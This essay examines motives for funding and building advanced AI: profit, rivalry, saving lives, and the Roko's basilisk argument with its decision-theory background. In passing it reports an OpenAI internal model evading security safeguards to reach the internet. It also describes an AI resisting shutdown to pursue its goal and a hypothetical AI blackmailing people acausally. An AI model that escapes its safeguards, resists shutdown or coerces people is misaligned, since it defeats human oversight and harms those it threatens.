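# Why people and firms fund or speed up AI development: motives beyond profit

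## Who builds and pays for advanced AI, and what counts as a motive

People and companies develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for several reasons, of which profit is the most familiar. Some hope it will cure diseases, some want to keep it from being controlled by people they trust less than themselves, and some are curious or attracted to power. A smaller number think that machine minds would be good in themselves, or that it is prudent to have helped a future AI before it arrives. These motives attract more scrutiny than those of carmakers, for example, because many of the people who build and pay for AI also say it could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction.

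Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 the best-known developers of such systems included Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Whether people could live safely alongside it depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, to illustrate a failure of alignment. A sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, since it could not pursue that goal once switched off.

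### The puzzle in autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They were worried about automated AI research, also known as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits again, according to *Top AI builders are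 telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

None of them stopped building. OpenAI launched its Astra model on 3 September, moments after admitting that it was less and less able to control or monitor its systems, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026). By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, and Google had released Gemini Neon. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz listed both for review in *AI #196*. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic had told buyers that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei himself has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and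 25%.

A prospectus alone would be weak evidence of what anyone believes. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter points out that companies about to sell shares commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Legal caution is a less likely explanation for Amodei's estimate and essays, or for the remark by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill all humans.

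Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, complained that AI builders talk as if they want someone to force them to slow down while they speed up as much as they can. He wrote that on 10 September, and the following months complicate it a little. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet, and that the company said the pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and set a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. These sacrifices were real but modest. The companies slowed parts of the work without changing their aim, and UA.News adds that Anthropic's smaller research runs continued during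 the delay.

Many insiders explain this by competition. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that no actor is willing to stop alone, which is why he and others want to slow down together. Competition may explain why a company already in the race continues, but not why it entered, why investors funded its entry, or why a researcher with other offers joined.

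(The puzzle only concerns people who accept the warnings. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the idea of a pause, and President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" that helps China. There is nothing odd about building a thing that one thinks is safe.)

### Who takes part

Founders decide to start a company and often control it long afterwards. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that Anthropic's seven founders have arranged its shares so that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. Outside investors who disliked the founders' motives would be unable to outvote them, though they could sell their shares.

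Researchers and engineers contribute skills that few others have. If they want to change their institution, they can either leave or stay and work from within, options that Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, calls "exit" and "voice", after the economist Albert Hirschman. Several researchers resigned in 2026, while most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* chose voice and kept their jobs. Umoh writes that the executives' dilemma is whether to slow the company down.

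Companies take part both as developers and as suppliers. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, and much of the money a developer raises goes to the firms that provide it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business on terms running into 2029. Musk therefore both competes with Anthropic and rents computing to it, and he has publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

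Investors supply the capital. They range from venture funds, which buy stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously, to large corporations and, since the share sale, members of the public. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it. TimesLIVE reports that more than $1 trillion has gone into chips, data centres and other infrastructure across the industry since 2022. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety. Investors read this warning and still bought shares, so their motives need explaining too.

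Philanthropists give money without expecting a financial return. They give much less than investors do, but their money can matter early on, when a project has nothing to sell. OpenAI, for example, began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donations.

Governments support AI development by permitting it, buying its products and passing laws, and they can withdraw each kind of support. The Trump administration has resisted any slowdown. It has also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Nolan writes, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. China proposes to regulate safety through duties on developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, according to the Cyprus Mail. Governments can have different motives from the firms in their countries, and national advantage is usually among a government's main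 ones.

### Funding, building and speeding up

These participants do three different things that arguments about motive often treat as one. Funding AI means providing money or credit for it. Building it means designing, training, testing and releasing the systems. Deliberately speeding it up means acting to make more capable AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

A pension fund that holds Anthropic shares because they are in a stock index is funding AI, but it has no view on how fast AI should be developed. A politician who blocks a safety law to beat China is trying to speed AI up, but doesn't build it. A safety researcher at a frontier company helps build AI but may want it to come later. A single company can also do some things that speed AI up and others that slow it down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, with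 a warning that rivals will beat the company if it fails to get there. Anthropic also now keeps its new models off that work for two weeks.

How strongly someone intends to speed up AI also doesn't determine how much they actually speed it up. The counterfactual effect of taking part is the difference between what happens when someone takes part and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company releases a model in March, and a rival would have released an equally capable one in June if the company had never existed. The company's counterfactual effect is that the capability arrived three months earlier, however many years its staff spent on the work. The same reasoning applies to a single employee. A September essay in the Indian magazine Down To Earth predicts that companies will simply replace staff who quit over safety, which implies that one resignation has a counterfactual effect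 near zero.

### Stated reason, operative motive and justification

A stated reason is the reason a person or firm gives for acting. An operative motive is the reason without which they would have acted differently. A justification is an argument that the act is right or sensible, and whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it or why.

One person can have many reasons for building AI, as Amodei does. In his September essay, he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He also argues that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, and he wants to show that a company can build carefully and succeed commercially. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei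 (2026) adds that he trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He then asked himself whether to work in the field at all, and part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI.

All of these are stated reasons, and some are also justifications. Anyone can examine the claim that authoritarian governments would otherwise take the lead, whereas his father's death explains why he feels the urgency but is not evidence of what AI can do. Which reasons are operative depends on whether he would still run Anthropic if AI were useless in medicine, if no dictatorship could build it, or if the company earned nothing. The answer may also have changed over time, since his reason for entering the field as a biologist in 2014 need not be his reason for staying as chief executive after a record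 share sale.

The test gives the wrong result when two reasons would each have been enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. Taking away either reason changes nothing, so neither seems to have mattered. The sensible fix is to take away both together, and to count both as motives if the person would then have acted differently. Many people in AI are probably in this position, because their salary and their convictions would each be enough reason to do the work.

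A firm's motives are also difficult to identify because many people contribute to its decisions. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for humanity's benefit, in Anthropic's prospectus. Investors can learn from it what the company professes, but much less about what would change the minds of those who run it. Even a short statement can attract signatories with a wide range of views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that one signatory of the July statement, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

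People can use a good argument as a pretext to hide their real motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge against Amodei's proposals for regulation. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Sacks also objected that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The first objection is about why Amodei wants the rules, and the second is about whether the rules are any good. They need different evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, Amodei could want the rules for selfish reasons even if they would prevent a disaster.

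A selfish motive can likewise accompany a sound argument. Amodei says openly that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. His company would benefit, which is a reason to check his reasoning carefully but does not make it wrong.

### Six families of motive

Each motive for taking part in AI development depends on a belief about the world. If that belief is wrong, the work may not bring what the person wants, even if the motive is sincere.

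| Motive | The claim that it depends on |
|---|---|
| Financial return and commercial rivalry | Advanced AI will earn very large sums, and the leading firms will keep enough of them to repay the investment. |
| Protecting oneself from a future AI | A powerful AI will exist and will treat people according to whether they helped it, so that help given now improves the helper's prospects. |
| Saving lives | AI will prevent deaths that nothing else would prevent as soon, and faster development will save more people than it endangers. |
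| Keeping the technology from someone worse | If careful developers hold back, a reckless or hostile one will build it anyway, and a careful developer who gets there first can change the outcome. |
| Belief that machine intelligence is good in itself | AI systems can have value of their own, enough to make up for a loss of human control or even for humanity's replacement. |
| Curiosity, recognition and the wish for control | The work will bring discovery or esteem to those who do it, or its builders will be able to direct what they have built. |

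The claim about the value of machine intelligence is partly moral, so experiments alone could not settle it. The other claims are mostly predictions. They are compatible with one another, and a founder could accept four of them at once.

Some sources give shorter lists. The essay in Down To Earth gives three reasons why companies press on: the benefits, the race, and the need to build dangerous AI in order to learn how to make it safe. The last reason justifies a way of working, and it is persuasive only to someone who already has a reason to want the technology built or who expects others to build it. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, list profit, competition and scientific progress, and add technical feasibility, meaning that people end up making whatever they can make. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*,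 similarly calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". If that forecast is correct, each participant has little effect on whether AI arrives, but the forecast doesn't give anyone a reason to want to be the one who builds it.

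## Financial return and commercial rivalry

Making money and keeping up with competitors are the most ordinary reasons to build AI, and neither requires unusual beliefs. Investors can buy shares in a frontier developer because they expect its sales to grow, whether they have never thought about superintelligence or take the danger seriously. The profits from a successful model go to the company and its shareholders, while a catastrophe would harm everyone, including the shareholders. But a shareholder who sells barely lowers the chance of a catastrophe and is certain to give up the return. Profit can therefore explain why people build something they fear, even if they are neither lying nor confused.

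### Revenue, valuations and spending in late 2026

Frontier AI already earns large sums. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. By 31 October, the company's annualized sales had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

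Anthropic's profits are less secure. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains that customers wanted more computing than the company had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. It also took a $2 billion non-cash charge, larger than the operating loss, for a programme that matches charitable donations. The headline net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is a poor measure of how the business performed. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The rise in Anthropic's value made these notes more valuable.

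Investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered in November, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The public offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and technology companies privately bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options and similar claims. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. They later fell below $83 but were 45% above that price by early December. Some of the demand for shares did not depend on buyers' views of AI, since the research firm Intropic expected index-tracking funds to buy roughly $19 billion of the stock.

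OpenAI's growth has slowed. Its third-quarter revenue rose by about 50% to roughly $10 billion, and it still made an operating loss, according to Expansión's *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba y enciende las alarmas* (2026). At the end of November, its annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Investors nonetheless valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing.

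Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion by the end of the decade. These commitments are about 11 times Anthropic's annualised revenue and 15 times OpenAI's. The payments are spread over years, but the companies are counting on a great deal of revenue they do not yet have.

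The largest technology companies are spending on a similar scale. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totalled $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. It could reach $740 billion in 2026, mostly for chips and data centres. The quarterly figures below come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, and the annual plans from LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company pays for its running costs and capital spending.

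| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about $200 billion | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | about $150 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

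These firms remain very profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, even though the firms pay it upfront. Some of the spending also meets demand from customers who are already paying. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in the third quarter.

### How investors' money shapes the developers

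In November, Google agreed to put another $10 billion into Anthropic, its direct competitor, and Nvidia invested the same amount. Google's investment is probably a way to earn money, because Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google. Financing Claude would be strange if Google only wanted its own Gemini models to win. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that several of the private buyers stand to gain if Anthropic's expansion increases demand for their chips and cloud services.

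Investors' motives also influence companies whose founders may care about something else. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes in 2022 that the goal people cited most inside the company was a $100 million revenue target. She later testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her OpenAI needed to reach it to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation. The technology news site GeekWire found her account in documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT became a hit, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it and told him that sooner was best.

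A founder who refused to work this way would risk running out of computing power. The developers that stay at the frontier are therefore mostly those that can keep raising money, whatever their founders want. An industry can behave as if profit drove it even when many of the people in it have other aims, provided that the few who care about returns hold the money. This is a large part of why the commercial explanation is so powerful.

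### Overspending and being left behind

In July 2024 a Barclays analyst asked Alphabet's executives whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (*2024 Q2 Earnings Call*, 2024). He explained that the equipment lasts a long time and that Google could use any surplus in its other products.

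Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, made a similar argument in September 2025. In an interview quoted by Smith (2025) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta ‘misspending a couple of hundred billion’*, he said that wasting "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate. But he saw a greater risk in a company expecting superintelligence in five years and being badly placed if it became possible in three.

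To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company wastes $200 billion if it builds fast and very capable AI does not arrive soon. If it builds slowly and such AI does arrive soon, it falls behind and loses $1.5 trillion of its value. Let *p* be the probability that the AI arrives soon. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × $200 billion from building fast and *p* × $1.5 trillion from building slowly. At *p* = 20%, these come to $160 billion and $300 billion, so the company should build fast. The two losses are equal when *p* is 200 ÷ 1,700, or about 12%. It can therefore be rational for an executive to build fast even if they think the AI probably won't arrive soon.

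Pichai's point about reuse strengthens the argument. If half of the surplus equipment is reused, the waste falls to $100 billion and the break-even probability falls to about 6%.

The example assumes that building fast guarantees the company a place at the front, but its rivals are building fast too. If the company would still have a 60% chance of falling behind, building fast prevents only 40% of the $1.5 trillion loss, and the break-even probability rises to 25%, which weakens the case for doing it. Meta may be in this position. In April 2026 it raised its spending plan to as much as $145 billion, while its AI app lagged behind competitors' and it had no cloud business to rent out its computing power. Zuckerberg conceded that he did not have "a very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop, as Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*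 reports.

The case for building fast also depends on whether a company could survive overspending. A company that would go bankrupt after wasting $200 billion can lose as much by building fast as by falling behind, so it should build fast only if *p* is above 50%. Analysts at the credit-rating firm Moody's warned in July 2026 that capital spending could "threaten credit quality" at six large AI spenders, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had very strong finances at the time, but the rival agency S&P rated Oracle, which also builds AI data centres, one notch above junk. Heavy spending has hurt even the strong companies, and Alphabet's market value fell by half a trillion dollars after its third-quarter results. Pichai and Zuckerberg were talking about their own firms, and a weaker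 borrower would take a much greater risk by copying them.

Neither executive's argument includes harm to anyone outside the company. Suppose that building fast also adds a 0.1% chance of human extinction, and that the company is worth $2 trillion. Its owners' expected financial loss from extinction is $2 billion, far less than the $140 billion that building fast saves at *p* = 20%. A purely commercial calculation would therefore still favor building fast, even though the same 0.1% amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion.

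### Why Microsoft backed OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. An unusual amount of the internal correspondence has since become public, so it is possible to compare what executives announced with what they told one another. (Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case, so the record is incomplete.)

Microsoft's interest in OpenAI began with its cloud business, Azure, which rents out computing power. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Nadella asked his team why Amazon's cloud division was among the donors and Microsoft was not. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 described OpenAI as a prestigious customer that could bring Azure a "halo effect". Microsoft won the business that year by offering computing power worth $50 million.

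Prestige alone did not persuade Microsoft to give OpenAI more computing. In 2017 OpenAI asked for much more of it, worth perhaps $300 million at list prices, to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI went to Google. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work. Scott worried that if Microsoft refused, OpenAI might leave for Amazon and disparage Azure on the way out.

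By June 2019 Scott was more frightened of Google. In an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), he told Nadella and Bill Gates that Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of BERT, a Google language model, even though it had the design. Meanwhile, Google had been adding the technology to Search and moving on to larger models. Scott wrote that he became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap, and concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, and wrote that it explained why he wanted the OpenAI deal.

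Scott gave the same account in court on 13 May 2026, testifying that both Microsoft and OpenAI had been behind Google. GeekWire's report of the hearing also describes the memo in which he and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. Scott warned the directors that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what infrastructure it needed to build.

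Hood expected most of the financial return to come from OpenAI's use of Azure. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits to protect its nonprofit mission, but she noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and probably not very constraining. By early 2023 Microsoft had set a target in its planning documents of a $92 billion return on about $13 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

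The 2019 email is better evidence than the testimony, because Scott wrote it to his superiors years before Microsoft had to defend the investment to a jury. Much of it is redacted, however, and other things besides fear of Google had changed since 2018. OpenAI had created a company that could take investment, and Nadella and Scott had come to think that its work on large language models was more promising than other approaches. Gates disagreed and wanted Microsoft to develop AI in-house. His plan also aimed to put Microsoft at the frontier, so rivalry explains that goal but not the choice of OpenAI, which came from a technical judgement. When the companies announced the deal, Nadella spoke of democratising AI and keeping it safe, but in the internal messages that are public, he and his colleagues wrote mostly about Google, Amazon and Azure.

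### What profit leaves unexplained

Commercial behaviour is weak evidence that someone wants money for its own sake. A founder whose only goal was to cure cancer would also need expensive computing, and so would seek investors and revenue and worry about rivals. Telling the motives apart requires looking at cases where people gave up money or had little prospect of making any.

OpenAI's first donors are one such case, though the motives of the companies among them are easy to explain. Amazon supplied $50 million of computing for $10 million and wanted marketing commitments in return. Individual donors could not gain shares, because OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit. When Scott heard in March 2018 that it was planning a commercial arm, he wondered whether the big donors knew, since he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed business.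 He was thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who then invested in the new for-profit company. An expected return can explain that investment, but it does not explain Hoffman's earlier gift well.

Some researchers also chose AI before large companies were competing to fund it. In 2019, Scott wrote, the core deep-learning teams within Microsoft's larger research groups were still very small. Ilya Sutskever had left Google for OpenAI in late 2015 (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). OpenAI was a nonprofit and could not offer him shares. Someone looking for the safest route to a fortune would have had little reason to leave a company as rich as Google for a new charity, though he may have been paid well, and working at a famous laboratory can make a researcher more valuable to later employers.

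Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company is also putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. If the founders mean to keep their promises, they want something other than to be as rich as possible. But they have not yet given most of this money, and World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* notes that their pledges are voluntary and revocable. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

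If the founders kept the promise, they would still have about $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each, so it would hardly change how they live. They would also keep control. Together they hold 50.1% of the votes through a special class of stock, and each can give away as much as 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how to cast those votes.

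## The argument that you should help a future AI so that it does not punish you

Roko's basilisk, the best-known argument for building AI to protect oneself, is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. If the threat were real, people would have a selfish reason to fund or build AI even if they expected to earn nothing from it. People usually retell the argument with the opposite conclusion from the one its inventor drew. Most people who have studied it reject it, as did most readers of the website where it first appeared, and nobody needs to act differently because they have heard of it.

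### Roko's post

A contributor called Roko published the argument on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Yudkowsky also worked at a small charity, then called the Singularity Institute, which hoped to ensure that the first superintelligence would be benevolent. Roko was an intern there at the time, according to RationalWiki's hostile but detailed article *Roko's basilisk*. The previous day he had written about some of the charity's donors, whose partners threatened to leave them for giving away too much money.

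Yudkowsky had proposed that a benevolent AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko wondered how such an AI would treat people who could have helped to create it sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent superintelligence might have saved many of them. It would therefore consider every day of delay terrible, and would have a reason to want people in the past to have given more toward creating it.

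Roko therefore suggested that the AI might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and had given less than all of their disposable income. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or permanent ruin, and to precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a response, whatever happens later. People who had never thought about the problem would enjoy the new world in peace, while perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help would suffer. Roko added that if people gave more out of fear, the AI would be even more likely to use the threat. He called this unjust, but "oh-so-very utilitarian".

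His post also suggested a way for donors to avoid punishment. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Someone who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to donate the winnings would therefore win in some branch and fund the AI there. Roko thought this might count as doing their share. When a reader asked whether he was doing it himself, he answered "sure".

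Roko argued against building this kind of AI, not for giving in to it. He wanted the charity to replace its proposed goal with one that could not lead an AI to threaten the people who were trying to reduce existential risks. When another commenter remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob to the charity's gates than money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. The premise "if people build it, it will punish those who did not help" can be a reason either to help or to make sure that nobody builds it. In the popular version, the same premise becomes a reason to help.

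### The ban that made it famous

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and, within four hours, deleted the post and the discussion under it. He left a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had mentioned that someone at the charity was having nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky then banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. He later explained that he had feared somebody might find a variant that worked, though he had never thought Roko was right, and that he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading the idea.

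The ban had the opposite effect. Outsiders assumed that LessWrong's members believed the argument, and the members could not use their own site to correct them. For several years, people who wanted to know what Roko had written mostly relied on RationalWiki, whose editors thought he was trying to raise money for Yudkowsky's project. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Gossip columns covered it in 2018 because a pun on its name had brought together Elon Musk and the singer Grimes. Yudkowsky has since called the deletion "a huge mistake".

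The name came from LessWrong readers, one of whom compared the post to a David Langford science-fiction story about an image that kills anyone who looks at it. The image is called a basilisk, after the legendary reptile. Roko's idea supposedly endangers people in a similar way, since the AI would punish only those who had known about it.

### How a later agent could seem to control an earlier one

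By the time the AI exists, people will already have either donated or not. Punishing those who did not would use up resources and could not change the past. To answer this objection, Roko relied on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, about whether a choice can matter apart from its physical effects.

The dispute is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects. Each player therefore gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

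*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a game in which a player faces a psychological twin, someone who reasons in exactly the same way. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The player's winnings are as follows.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Player defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

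Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best physical consequences. A player who follows it reasons that she cannot affect her twin's choice in the other room, and that she gets $1,000 more by defecting whatever that choice is. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and leave with $1,000 each.

Someone who follows a logical decision theory also considers how her choice correlates with the choices of agents who reason like her or predict what she will do. Functional decision theory is one such theory, and Roko used an earlier one by Yudkowsky, timeless decision theory. A player who follows such a theory reasons that her twin will reach the same conclusion she does. They will either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000, so she cooperates.

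Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, replaces the twin with a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969 as a case in which two standard principles of choice conflict. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

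A follower of causal decision theory takes both boxes, because the million is already there or it isn't, and the second box adds $1,000 either way. A follower of functional decision theory treats her choice and the prediction as two results of the same reasoning. She expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if she takes only the closed box and 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes only the closed box. With these prizes, she would do the same for any predictor who was right more than 50.05% of the time.

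This reasoning does not require anything to travel back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. The philosopher David Lewis (1979) had already argued that a prisoner's dilemma against a replica is a Newcomb problem, since the player gets his million only if the replica does not take the thousand.

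A correlation between a choice and a bad outcome is not always a reason to choose differently. In another puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers die of cancer more often, but no prediction of their decisions causes the lesion. Someone who enjoys smoking therefore gains nothing by refusing a cigarette, and under both functional and causal decision theory, she should smoke.

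*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% favoured taking one. Philosophers in general were more evenly split, with 39% for two boxes and 31% for one. Roko's argument therefore depends on an AI that reasons in a way most decision theorists think is mistaken.

To see how the blackmail would work, suppose Bob is a computer program and Alice lives long before him but can read all of his code. Bob wants Alice to leave him money. He could reward her if she does and punish her if she doesn't.

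If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice has no reason to fear punishment. By the time Bob starts running, the money is either there or not, and punishing her would only leave him worse off. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he may notice that Alice worked out what he would do before he did it, which makes her the predictor in Newcomb's problem and him the player. Punishing her would be a pure loss to him at the time, like leaving the $1,000 behind, but Alice gives in to the kind of agent who would accept that loss. Bob therefore resolves to punish her if she refuses, Alice foresees this, and she gives in. This is acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim predicts what the threatener will do, with no message or physical influence passing from him to her.

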